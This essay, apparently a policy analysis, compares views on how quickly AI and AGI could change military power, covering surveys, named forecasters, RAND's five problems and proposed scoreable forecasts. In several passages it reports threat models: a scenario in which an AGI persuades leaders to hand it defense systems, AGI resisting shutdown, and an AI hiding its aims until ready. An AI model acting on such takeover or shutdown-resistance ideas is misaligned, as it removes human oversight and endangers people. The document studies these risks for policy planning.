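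The sample also can't represent the whole profession. It was a convenience sample, drawn from 350 invitations that the institute sent through its professional networks and participants' suggestions. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence, supported the work. People who worry about advanced AI were probably more likely to take part, which would make the dates too early for the profession as a whole. That bias makes the answers about institutions a little more striking, since even people interested in powerful AI gave them. But most respondents had worked in government and had their own reasons to complain about procurement.

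The dates deserve some caution because 17 of the 111 respondents gave their early, middle and late estimates out of order. The survey also closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the answers do not reflect it.

### What practitioners want and what they fear

In their written answers, the practitioners widely agreed that AI should "augment, not replace" expert human judgment, and many considered the systems of mid-2026 too unreliable for anything more. This is a preference that resembles the enabling-technology model, not a forecast. Only 10 percent chose general-purpose systems with a high degree of autonomy when asked which kind of AI developers should prioritize.

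Their fears were closer to the strategic-actor model. Sixty-two percent ranked AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command among the top three military risks, and 39 percent ranked people gradually handing over control to AI among the top three threats to national security in general. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. Many practitioners, then, want AI to be an enabling technology but think it may become a strategic actor. The same person can use the first model to plan a budget and the second to think about disasters.

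Some respondents rejected the choice between enabling technology and autonomous actor. One complained that officials treat AI as a tool to acquire when it is "a strategic environment that reshapes deterrence, escalation, and decision timelines". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues explain that a government can choose whether to use a tool, but it already operates inside an environment. A country that refused to use any AI would still have to make decisions fast enough to survive an attack by a country that used it. This view implies that a government can't set its own pace of adoption, although the history of electricity might lead a reader to assume it can. The view doesn't require AI to have goals or even to be superhuman.

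The institute presents this as something "experts urge", but it came from only some of the written answers. In the survey's foreword, the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and the retired general Jack Shanahan treat it as a reason to redesign how armed forces fight instead of buying better versions of what they have. People who use the enabling-technology model have recommended the same thing for years.

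### Assimilation and uncertainty

For their OpenAI paper, Pruet and colleagues interviewed 18 senior people, including former defense officials, leaders of nuclear weapons laboratories and economists. The interviewees often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, said that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process". He compared the military to somebody sitting in front of a feast with their jaw wired shut, which implies that better models would not help a military that can't adopt them.

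People who emphasize absorbing existing AI can feel as much urgency as those who expect superintelligence. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig doubts that AGI is a useful concept, because AI improves quickly at some things and slowly at others. But he wants the government to put vastly more effort into absorbing the AI it already has, without waiting to see what comes next.

Shanahan, who used to run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee thought officials had enough information but lacked a "visceral belief" in it. On this account, some officials have not adopted either model and are waiting for someone to settle the matter. Because Shanahan took part in both the interviews and the survey's foreword, the two sources are not entirely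 independent.

Pruet and colleagues also observe that much of the argument about timing has shrunk to whether far more capable AI is two years away or ten. They consider both very short compared with the pace at which security institutions change. The earlier calculation of adoption lags gives a rough idea of how much the remaining disagreement matters. It produced a lag of 3.8 years if AI could speed up most of the work of adoption, and 14.6 years if it could speed up only a small share. Adding the time until AGI arrives gives these totals:

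| | Fast adoption | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in 2 years | 5.8 years | 16.6 years |
| AGI in 10 years | 13.8 years | 24.6 years |

A forecaster who expects AGI in ten years and fast adoption expects a changed army almost three years sooner than one who expects AGI in two years and slow adoption. Their disagreement about adoption shifts the expected date by 10.8 years, and their disagreement about AGI's arrival shifts it by eight. But the adoption lags assume that people working alone would need 20 years. If they needed only ten, the disagreement about adoption would shift the date by 5.4 years, and the arrival date would matter more. The two would matter equally if people needed about 15 years. The example also assumes that armies do nothing to prepare before AGI arrives, which is unlikely.

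### Ten people in one table

The table below sorts ten people by when they expect AGI or something like it and by the role they give it. "Soon" means within about ten years of when they wrote. People are in the actor column if they expect AI itself to do the research or make the decisions that settle the outcome, or to escape human control.

| Expected arrival | AI as enabler | AI as actor |
|---|---|---|
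| Soon | None of the ten | Aschenbrenner, Beall, Brundage, Kokotajlo, Zweibelson |
| Late or never | Kreps, Lindsay | None of the ten |
| Left open | Fearon, Horowitz, Scharre | None of the ten |

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo are easy to classify because both expect AI to automate research within years. Miles Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, avoids the term AGI where he can. His forecast that AI will be able to do most computer work by the end of 2027 does not cover robots. The dangers he describes include people losing control of an advanced AI and a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before anyone can stop them, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010.

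Brundage accepts much of what supporters of the other view would say about institutions. He expects procurement rules, aversion to risk and a preference for human control to slow the military's use of AI. But he doesn't expect these constraints to last long, because he thinks governments will find it intolerable to be slower than a rival. This prediction about how governments behave under pressure could be wrong even if his date for AI is right.

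Mark Beall, who used to work at the Pentagon, told an audience in May 2025 that the United States might have about a thousand days before AGI. Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, distinguishes two races. The first is the familiar competition between the United States and China for economic and military supremacy, for which he wants the Pentagon to adopt AI in months instead of years. In the second, humanity is racing against its own creations, and he wants a "grand bargain" with China because he thinks no army could defeat an escaped superintelligence. He warns officials against treating AGI as "merely another technology", but his advice on the first race would also suit someone who saw AGI that way.

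Ben Zweibelson goes furthest in treating AI as an autonomous actor. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, he expects AGI within a decade and argues that existing theories of war will not apply to it. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which does only what people designed it to do, an AGI could change its own purpose. In his opening scenario, an American AGI persuades the country's leaders to give it access to all defense systems and takes full control on May 27, 2030. Within 12 hours, a Chinese AGI responds, and the two destroy each other along with nearly all advanced technology. The scenario deals with the adoption problem in only one sentence, by having the leaders agree to the AGI's request.

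Zweibelson sorts people in the debate into three "tribes". "Boomers" expect AI to remain a useful technology under human control, "doomers" expect a catastrophe, and "groomers" think careful management could bring enormous benefits. The labels aren't neutral, because he defines boomers as people in denial about where AI is going, which would include even someone with a good argument for slow change.

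In the enabler column, Lindsay gives AGI almost no chance even by 2041 and expects the future of military automation to be as long and complicated as its past. Fearon deliberately leaves the date open. He uses the word AGI for everything from today's models to superintelligence, and says his argument about nuclear weapons does not depend critically on when the more powerful kinds arrive. He also says he has no considered view on the danger of AI with its own agency, so his place in the column partly reflects what he chose not to write about.

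Horowitz and his co-editors introduced the same collection as part of a debate about "whether, when, and in what form" AGI will arrive. Horowitz is in the enabler column because he has consistently treated AI as a general-purpose technology.

Scharre is the hardest to place. He led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, according to 80,000 Hours. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, he compared AI to electricity. But CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) describes his warning of a "battlefield singularity", the point when AI has replaced people in much of the military and war moves too fast for humans to follow. He is in the enabler column because armed forces would reach that point by adopting many machines for their own purposes. Judged only by the result, he could reasonably go in the other column.

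### Kreps on AGI as infrastructure

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, expects AGI to be very capable but still treats it as an enabler. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she defines AGI as a system that reasons, learns and plans autonomously across many fields, and she expects it in 15 to 30 years. She calls it "cognitive infrastructure" and says it is "not an artificial person". Governments would use it, for example, to estimate how a rival might react to sanctions or how a blockade would affect politics at home.

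Kreps argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. States arm against each other partly because they can't tell what their rivals have or intend, and AI makes this uncertainty worse than nuclear weapons did, since nobody can count algorithms from a satellite. The longer it lasts, the more chances for a mistake. She therefore thinks a fast and fairly open race could be safer than a slow and secret one. Once AGI exists, rivals could run similar simulations of a crisis and reach similar estimates of where each move would lead.

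Kreps's argument is weakest on openness. She admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and she suggests partial measures, such as tracking computing power and electricity use. But an AGI that can predict how a rival will respond to a blockade can also help plan the blockade. Even if two governments agree on the likely result of a move, one might still make it because it expects to gain.

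Kreps's view of AGI's role also affects what she worries about. An AI that models an adversary's intentions and plans across diplomacy and logistics could do much of what Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo describe. But Kreps leaves the decisions with governments and concentrates on whether they will misunderstand each other. Brundage assumes AI will have similar abilities, doubts that people will keep control, and concludes that speed itself is the danger.

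### People who do not fit

All five people who expect AGI soon treat it as an actor, and both who expect it late or never treat it as an enabler. We cannot tell from these seven alone whether the dates they expect or the models they use explain their views on pace. The three who leave the date open help a little, because they show that a forecaster can choose the enabling-technology model without first deciding when AGI will come.

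Others outside these ten hold the views in the empty boxes. Many of the surveyed practitioners seem to expect AGI soon but see it as an enabler. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* asked what a superhuman actor would do, without assuming that one would arrive early. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and says that nobody knows whether AGI is possible, but that governments should take precautions because it could escape human control. Views on AGI's date and its role can therefore vary independently, even if well-known forecasters tend to combine them in the same two ways.

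Allan Dafoe has worked within both framings. He co-wrote the study of electricity, which points to slow military change. In February 2025, he helped update Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous abilities in its most advanced models. The two are compatible, because an army might take decades to reorganize around AI, while a company could have a dangerous model on its own computers next year.

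### Other explanations for the disagreement

Beliefs about what AI can learn might explain both the dates and the models, which could be why the two go together in the table. Brundage relies on what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that large amounts of computing power and data have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. He adds that AI can now learn by trial and error, and so could exceed people at anything that provides feedback. If he is right, AGI should come soon and be able to do much of the work of adapting armies to itself. Lindsay believes that computers can't form the commitments that judgment requires, which would mean that AGI will not come soon and that armies will always need people to do the adapting.

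Evidence can partly settle the technical dispute. Brundage expected AI to be superhuman at almost all aspects of coding by the end of 2025. That was too early, given how often OpenAI's agents still failed at research tasks in October 2026, though they were improving quickly. His reasoning also suggests that AI could progress more slowly in war than in coding, because a program gives feedback within seconds and a country may fight only one major war in a generation.

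People also answer different questions. Fearon asks whether AGI would let one state conquer another that has nuclear weapons, and Kokotajlo asks how quickly AI can improve AI. Both could be right, in which case AI would improve very quickly and nuclear weapons would still protect states from conquest, as they have for the past eighty years.

Lindsay attributes much of the excitement to incentives. AI companies attract investment by promising superintelligence, and defense contractors win budgets by warning that China may get there first. He compares this to earlier warnings of catastrophic cyberwar, which drew attention away from espionage, a much more common problem. Some of the surveyed practitioners also accused companies of defining AGI in whatever way would attract investors.

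Incentives influence what people publish, but they predict individual views poorly. Zweibelson published his article with a military press and Beall came from the Pentagon, yet both expect AI to be an autonomous strategic actor. OpenAI would seem to benefit from the idea that its models decide everything, but its paper quotes Danzig saying that they don't. Scholars of military organizations have an incentive too, since their expertise matters more if organizations determine the outcome. A forecast can still be correct if the forecaster benefits from it.

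CSIS's *Help Wanted* contrasts AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity, with AI as a "tsunami". Electricity took decades to spread, so a forecaster who starts from that comparison assumes a long lag before looking at any evidence about AI, while one who starts from a tsunami assumes almost none. Framing probably influences forecasts most in this way, but this is hard to prove because people who already expect rapid change will also find the tsunami comparison more natural.

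Researchers could separate some of these explanations with an experiment. They would tell every participant that AGI will arrive in 2032, then describe it to half of them as a technology that armed forces use and to the other half as a staff of artificial experts with exactly the same abilities. Both groups would then estimate how many years an army would need to change. Any consistent difference between their answers would come from the description. Without such an experiment, the institute could still learn something by surveying the same 111 people again, since they first answered before the Hugging Face disclosures and the faster AI progress of the autumn. If their dates for AGI have moved several years earlier and they still expect armies to take as long to adapt, then timelines explain less of the disagreement than the forecasters' arguments about timelines suggest.

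## How the two sides talk past each other

People who model AI as an enabling technology and people who model it as a strategic actor read and quote each other, but many of their exchanges settle nothing because the reply is about a different kind of AI or uses a different standard of proof. Nobody has yet built the machines they are arguing about, so neither side has much direct evidence. If one side can shift the burden of proof to the other, it can count this lack of evidence in its favor.

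### One word for different systems

Rendall and colleagues complain that scholars of international relations have "focused overwhelmingly" on narrow AI. They call any analysis "drastically incomplete" if it ignores the possibility that people will lose control of a superintelligence. Horowitz's 2018 article leaves out that possibility, but he said he was writing about narrow AI. The confusion begins when a reader applies his conclusions to every kind of AI.

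In a similar argument over *AI as Normal Technology*, the AI Futures Project objected that the 50 or so prediction programs Narayanan and Kapoor had examined were "very different from the language models of today". If so, the 50 cases are weak evidence about general models. They still show that institutions adopt software slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, which applies to armies whatever software they use.

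The term AGI causes even more confusion. Kreps and colleagues did not ask the contributors to their collection to use a particular definition. Fearon chose a very broad one, while Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, required that AGI be able to improve itself. The table compares their definitions with Lindsay's and the one in the survey of national security practitioners.

| Source | What counts as AGI | Expected arrival |
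|---|---|---|
| Fearon | Computers that do what only people could do until recently, or what people can't do | Weaker forms already exist |
| Mueller | AI that does a broad range of important tasks better than people and improves itself | Not before the 2030s |
| Surveyed practitioners | AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 (median) |
| Lindsay | A single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas | Almost certainly not by 2041 |

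The statement "AGI will exist by 2030" is already true by Fearon's definition and almost certainly false by Lindsay's. Lindsay and Brundage therefore disagree less than they seem to. Brundage expects AI that can do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and Lindsay accepts that AI will outperform people at many specific tasks. Both could be right about this and still disagree about whether an AI that falls short in some areas could change the balance of power.

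Writers can also make AGI seem close or distant by choosing which survey result to cite. An article in Lawfare reports that AI researchers don't see a 50 percent chance of full labor automation until the 2100s, while Rendall and colleagues report a 50 percent chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Both figures probably come from the same survey, which asked separately about tasks and about whole occupations.

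The definition also determines what each side has to prove. Under Lindsay's definition, a believer has to show that one machine could beat people at everything. Under a very broad definition, a believer can present every impressive new product as AGI, and the skeptic has to rebut each example. Fearon had a good reason to choose a broad definition, because people have predicted a military revolution from every kind of AI, including today's models, and he wanted to answer them all. But a conclusion about every kind of AI together may hold for only some of them.

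Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale. The AI Futures Project answered with a joke paper from 2017, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the same kind of argument to conclude that no machine could be larger than a human. It is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet obviously is. This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless because its definition is vague. It is less useful to a forecaster who has to judge whether a particular model is superintelligent, because that model may be a borderline case, like the snake.

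### "Might" and "will"

In his Senate testimony, Mitre said that AGI "might enable a significant first-mover advantage" through the sudden emergence of a wonder weapon. He used "might" or "could" for all five of the problems he described. The next day, The Washington Times (2025) opened its story with RAND's warning that lawmakers "need to prepare for the sudden emergence" of such weapons. Mitre did want the government to prepare, and the story later quoted his "might" correctly. But a reader who stopped after the first sentence would think that RAND expected these weapons to appear. In June 2025, Mitre told another audience that none existed yet.

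Suppose an analyst thinks AGI has a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2035 and, if it does, a 25 percent chance of producing a wonder weapon by then. The overall chance that AGI produces a wonder weapon by 2035 is then 10 percent. A critic who accuses this analyst of predicting wonder weapons is attacking a claim that the analyst considers 90 percent likely to be false.

RAND's leaders have explained why they work on AGI without predicting it. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call AI that matches or exceeds people a "technically credible possibility". They argue that assuming otherwise could leave the United States "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". That is a good reason to plan, since governments plan for many events they don't expect, but it isn't evidence that AGI is close. Because they give no probability, nobody can later check whether their judgment was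 sound.

Lindsay reads *AI 2027* as a prophecy. He writes of "prophetic technologists" who announce that a godlike machine will arise in 2027, and he quotes a long passage from the scenario to show how alarming it is. Most of that passage is questions that worry the scenario's fictional officials, such as "What if AI undermines nuclear deterrence?" The scenario also has two incompatible endings, so it can't be a prophecy of either. But its title names the year that Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought most likely. Writers can also shield a scenario from criticism by treating it as a forecast when it comes true and as an illustration when it doesn't. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have mostly avoided this by publishing grades for their own predictions.

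Readers can also overlook the conditions in a reassuring argument and mistake advice about what states should do for a guarantee. Fearon writes that AGI will not undo the nuclear revolution, but his claim that nuclear states are extremely hard to conquer applies to those whose forces are "properly configured". He accepts that AGI could improve a rival's chances of a successful first strike, and that the speed of the response would depend on political and organizational circumstances. A government that put off protecting its launchers for ten years could not rely on his conclusion.

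### A capable model and a fielded force

Rendall and colleagues mention the objection that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before anyone can use them. They then write that "if such change unfolds", the implications for international relations will be profound. People who use the enabling-technology model would want to spend most of the discussion on whether it will unfold.

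*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion, that "security cannot be preserved on the present course", partly because AI changes faster than defense planners are prepared for. This may be right, but to support it, a forecaster would also have to estimate how quickly opponents could turn better AI into better forces. A country becomes less secure when an opponent fields something that defeats its defenses, and that can happen much later than the advance in AI that made it possible.

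Mitre's example of a model that can do the work of a million programmers makes a better case for rapid change, because software needs no factories. But even if the model could write a million security fixes in a day, government agencies would still have to install them without breaking anything. An attacker might need less time, so the same model could help attackers sooner than defenders.

The opposite mistake is to assume that AI can't do a job because no institution uses it for that job. The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor made this mistake by studying official prediction tools, because the technology had "simply passed them by". Similarly, a general could see no AI in an army's official planning process while half the staff used it to write drafts.

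In both cases, one side leaves the other to explain the gap between what a model can do and how armies use it. One side expects the model to matter because it exists, while the other doubts that it will because no army depends on it. To estimate the adoption lag, for example with the formula described earlier, each side has to give a number and defend it.

RAND's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* tries to separate invention from use by describing five races between the United States and China, of which the race to AGI is only one. The United States might have a narrow lead in that race, but its position in the other four is "far more precarious". Saying that one country is ahead in AI therefore means little unless the speaker specifies which race.

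Fearon thinks AGI may matter most militarily to whoever uses it to make their defense industry radically more efficient. He argues that this would require solving political and organizational problems that depend more on a country's society and government than on AGI. *AI 2027* addresses these problems directly with its special economic zones. The two sides could have a more useful argument about whether a government would create such zones, because both have evidence on that political question.

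### Calvinball and gorillas

In the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, Calvinball is a game whose players make up the rules as they go along. Fearon uses the phrase "AGI Calvinball" for discussions in which AGI can have any ability that the laws of physics allow. He illustrates it with a series of imaginary threats and responses:

- If AGI could take over a country's nuclear command system, the country could physically separate the system from outside networks.
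- If AGI could then brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, Fearon isn't sure what anybody could do. But he also doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's top five problems at that point.
- If AGI could build a perfect missile shield, an enemy could smuggle bombs into the country.
- If AGI could detect every smuggler, Fearon answers only, "That would really be something."

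Lindsay adds that if AGI could do anything at all, the only rational policy would be to destroy every AGI project immediately, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. This argument is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to bring almost unlimited military power and wants the United States to get there first, but less of a problem for people who already want to stop AGI development. Lindsay quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs.

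Fearon's argument leads to the strongest complaint against the strategic-actor model, that its users can answer any obstacle by assuming a more intelligent AI. The AI Futures Project comes close to doing this. It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become so capable that opponents' calculations about what AI can't do are "moot". If AI becomes that capable, the forecast could still be right, but skeptics couldn't test it by studying submarines, factories or radio links, because no finding could count against it.

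Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Before modern medicine, people would have found viruses hard to imagine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They suggest that people debating whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas discussing how humans could defeat them. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that nobody should mistake the fastest human runner's 25 miles per hour for the speed limit of the universe.

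The comparison with the runner works well against Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They assumed that people are already close to the limit. The comparison works less well against Fearon, because his limits, such as the general's private coin toss, don't depend on how clever people are.

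Rendall and colleagues also seem to misread Fearon when they suggest that he uses the difficulty of defining superintelligence to discount the threat. He uses it as a reason to start with what a superintelligence could not do. The gorilla comparison is also a problem for confident forecasts of what AI will do, because gorillas who can't imagine a rifle can't predict when or whether humans will defeat them. Rendall and colleagues accept that the effects of superintelligence are very hard to predict, then move on to whether people would stay in control. That is an important question, but Fearon wasn't trying to answer it.

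Fearon occasionally invents capabilities for the defender as his argument needs them. Submarines and mobile launchers must receive some orders by radio, and he writes that he "would be surprised if there were not clever ways" to make these links impenetrable. He suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. This would keep an enemy from reading or forging the orders, but it would not stop jamming, and he doesn't estimate how long any of these protections would take to introduce. Both sides of the debate should follow the same rules. They could agree in advance on what the AI can do and when the opponent gets a similar one, then count the time and cost of every attack and countermeasure.

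### Hype and complacency

Lindsay calls much of the talk about AGI "bullshit", a term he takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech meant to persuade without regard for truth. He argues that stories about AGI contradict themselves, and that anything follows from a contradiction, which logicians call the principle of explosion. His main example is Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt, Craig Mundie and Eleanor Runde. They describe AI as both a source of order in the world and a destabilizing force, and expect leaders to be unable to trust their best intelligence while machines kill people with very little uncertainty.

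These claims are loose, but they don't contradict each other. A technology can break up one international order and then shape the next. A missile can hit its exact target while the president has no idea whether it was the right one. A forecaster also learns little about the machines from the charge of bullshit, because someone who doesn't care whether a claim is true can still happen to be right.

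Some of Lindsay's claims are much easier to test, especially his claim that the chance of AGI by 2041 is near zero. He also lists ordinary dangers that he thinks people overlook in the excitement, including officers who depend too much on AI and long, bloody wars that AI fails to win. The war in Iran partly fits the last danger, though nobody has shown that faith in AI caused it.

The AI Futures Project accuses the other side of complacency. It cites a March 2020 article in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the coronavirus. "Growthers" looked at how fast it was spreading and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world usually doesn't change so quickly. The project compares Narayanan and Kapoor to the base-raters because they classed catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, which it considers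 an example of a kind of reasoning error that "tends toward catastrophe".

The Lawfare article uses different historical examples, comparing fears of AGI by 2027 to the red scares of the Cold War and to the domino theory that helped lead the United States into Vietnam. Some past alarms were justified and others weren't, and the AI Futures Project admits that a critic could cite the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. The choice of a single example mostly reflects what its author already believes about AI. It would be more informative to collect all the warnings that looked similar at the time and count how many came true.

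People who use the strategic-actor model also have good reason to complain that their opponents predict slow change without saying how slow. In 2025, the AI Futures Project reported that it could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a percentage chance of transformative AI by any particular year, so it had to guess 50 to 100 years from their analogy with the Industrial Revolution. A forecaster who predicts only gradual change can call almost any surprise gradual afterwards.

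Narayanan and Kapoor had argued against using such numbers because a forecaster of AI catastrophe has neither past cases nor known rules to work from. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. This is a fair reason to distrust anyone's exact figures, but it should also make Narayanan and Kapoor less confident that the transformation will take decades. The AI Futures Project points out that being very uncertain about a danger is not a reason to act as if it didn't exist.

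Rendall and colleagues argue that it would be foolish to ignore the danger even if one thinks the concerns are probably unfounded. The defense think tank CNAS (2025) similarly argues that uncertainty does not excuse policymakers from taking precautions. They are right about preparation, since people insure their houses without expecting a fire. But this reasoning doesn't apply to forecasting, because an event with a 5 percent chance of happening is no more likely if it would be a catastrophe.

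Exaggerating the danger can also be dangerous. A government that worries about losing control of AI has a reason to slow down, but it has a reason to hurry if it worries that a rival will get AGI first. Fearon worries that this fear of a rival will lead to costly or dangerous policies. Mueller adds that stability depends less on how close AGI really is than on how close leaders think it is. A leader who believed a rival was a year away might order an attack on the rival's datacenters, even if the rival's project was about to fail.

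### RAND's five hard problems

Mitre and Joel Predd, his colleague at RAND, tried to give the government a way to plan without first deciding which model is right. Their list of "five hard national security problems" includes both models.

| Problem | Model | What could happen | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Mostly strategic-actor | AGI suddenly produces a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to respond in kind | Whether the weapon works before rivals can protect themselves |
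| Systemic shifts | Enabling-technology | AGI changes contests such as hiding against finding, or precision against mass | How well each country adopts it |
| Empowered nonexperts | Enabling-technology, but outside the armed forces | AGI explains to people how to make dangerous weapons | Whether they can carry out the practical steps |
| Artificial entities | Strategic-actor | AGI escapes its operators and resists attempts to turn it off | Whether its goals match theirs |
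| Instability | Either | Governments race or attack because of what they expect AGI to do | What leaders believe |

Mitre and Predd did not sort the problems this way, and some of the problems could be sorted differently. A wonder weapon would fit the enabling-technology model if people designed it with AI's help over many years. It belongs mostly to the strategic-actor model because Mitre and Predd expect it to appear suddenly. The enabling-technology model doesn't always lead to slow change. In the third problem, a small group that wants to release a pathogen doesn't have to rewrite doctrine or persuade a procurement office.

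The sorting also shows where people differ in emphasis. Fearon considers wonder weapons and systemic shifts too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or preemptive attacks. He wants more attention to nonexperts and, to some extent, to instability. Rendall and colleagues worry most about artificial entities, the one problem on which Fearon offers no considered view. Fearon and Rendall could therefore accept the whole list and still want a government to fund different things.

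The list gives no probabilities or dates, and it uses one term for both human-level and superhuman AI. Mitre has stressed that progress on one problem may make another worse. For example, a government might distribute powerful models widely so that its armed forces adopt them sooner, but this could also give nonexperts access to them. Keeping the models secret to prevent that might make its rivals more suspicious. Choosing between such policies requires some idea of how likely each problem is.

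Accounts of even the second problem can differ. In his testimony, Mitre put more weight on adopting AGI well than on inventing it first. A summary of a talk he gave three months later describes a country that might gain a decisive strategic advantage "as the first adopter". The two statements are compatible, but the second presents a gradual shift as a race that one country could win outright.

Mitre proposed using the five problems to evaluate the US National Defense Strategy. They suit that purpose well because an official can check whether the strategy answers each one. Other RAND researchers have looked for policies that both sides could support. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that people need a way to live with AI while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and that rival powers need enough stability to make this possible.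 Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prioritize avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Both proposals let people act before they agree on a forecast, but how much to spend on each protection still depends on how likely the danger is.

RAND also runs exercises called Day After AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants receive a scenario that is both an immediate crisis and a sign of larger changes to come, then discuss what it means with a simulated national security adviser. Because everyone has to start from the scenario, skeptics can't spend the meeting arguing that it will never happen, and the discussion stays on what a government should do if it did. The exercises provide no evidence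 about whether the scenario will happen.

### A forecast that both sides could score

Both sides could agree that "AI will transform the military balance by 2035" and mean different things by it. One forecaster might be thinking of cheap drones in every army, and another of an AI general that no human can beat. In 2035, each could look at the same world and claim to have been right. The table below replaces that sentence with three forecasts, for AI as an adviser, a delegated commander and an independent actor. The thresholds are suggestions.

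| | Adviser | Delegated commander | Independent actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Wins at least 15 of 20 simulated campaigns against experienced human staffs with equal forces | Same | Keeps operating for 24 hours after its operators try to stop it |
| Level of war | Operational | Operational | Any |
| Authority | None; a commander approves every plan | Commands at least 5,000 troops or 500 uncrewed vehicles for 72 hours, though people can stop it | None for the action it takes |
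| Opponent | An equal force with jammers, decoys and year-old commercial AI | Same | Any country's armed forces |
| Date | By December 31, 2035 | By December 31, 2035 | By December 31, 2035 |
| Observable result | The force reaches its objectives in at least six more of 20 exercises than the same force with a human staff and no AI | In at least six more of 20 exercises than the same force under a human commander with an AI adviser | An official inquiry finds that the AI caused military damage that nobody had ordered |

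The numbers are high enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. If the AI and the human staffs were equally good, the AI would win 15 or more of 20 campaigns only about 2 percent of the time. If each force had an even chance of success in every exercise, the force favored by the forecast would succeed in at least six more exercises than the other about 4 percent of the time.

The forecast about a delegated commander contains three questions, which people should answer separately:

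1. Will an AI pass the capability threshold by the end of 2030?
2. If it does, will the United States or China give it the authority described in the table by the end of 2035?
3. If one of them does, will the AI achieve the result described in the table by the same date?

Suppose one forecaster expects rapid progress in AI but slow armies, and answers 90, 20 and 60 percent. Another expects slow progress in AI but bold armies, and answers 30, 60 and 60 percent. Each set of answers multiplies to 10.8 percent, so the two would seem to agree completely if asked only for the overall chance.

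The Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an AI passes the threshold by 2030, the first forecaster scores 0.01 on the first question and the second forecaster scores 0.49. If no army then gives it command, the first forecaster scores 0.04 on the second question and the other scores 0.36. If no AI passes the threshold, the first forecaster scores 0.81 on the first question, the second scores 0.09, and neither receives a score on the other two questions. Events with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often, so one result proves little and the forecasters would need to answer many such questions.

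Changing one condition in a scenario can greatly change the forecast. A forecaster who gives an AI commander a 60 percent chance of success against an ordinary army might give it 1 percent against a nuclear power that can threaten to retaliate. Fearon and Aschenbrenner would probably disagree much more about the second case than about the first.

Armed forces would keep many of the results secret, so an auditor with access to them would have to publish only a yes or no. Even an honest exercise would leave out some of what happens in a war. The independent-actor question is the hardest to score, because an AI with its own aims might hide them until it was ready to act, as Bostrom imagined. A "no" in 2035 could mean that no such AI existed or that nobody had noticed it yet.
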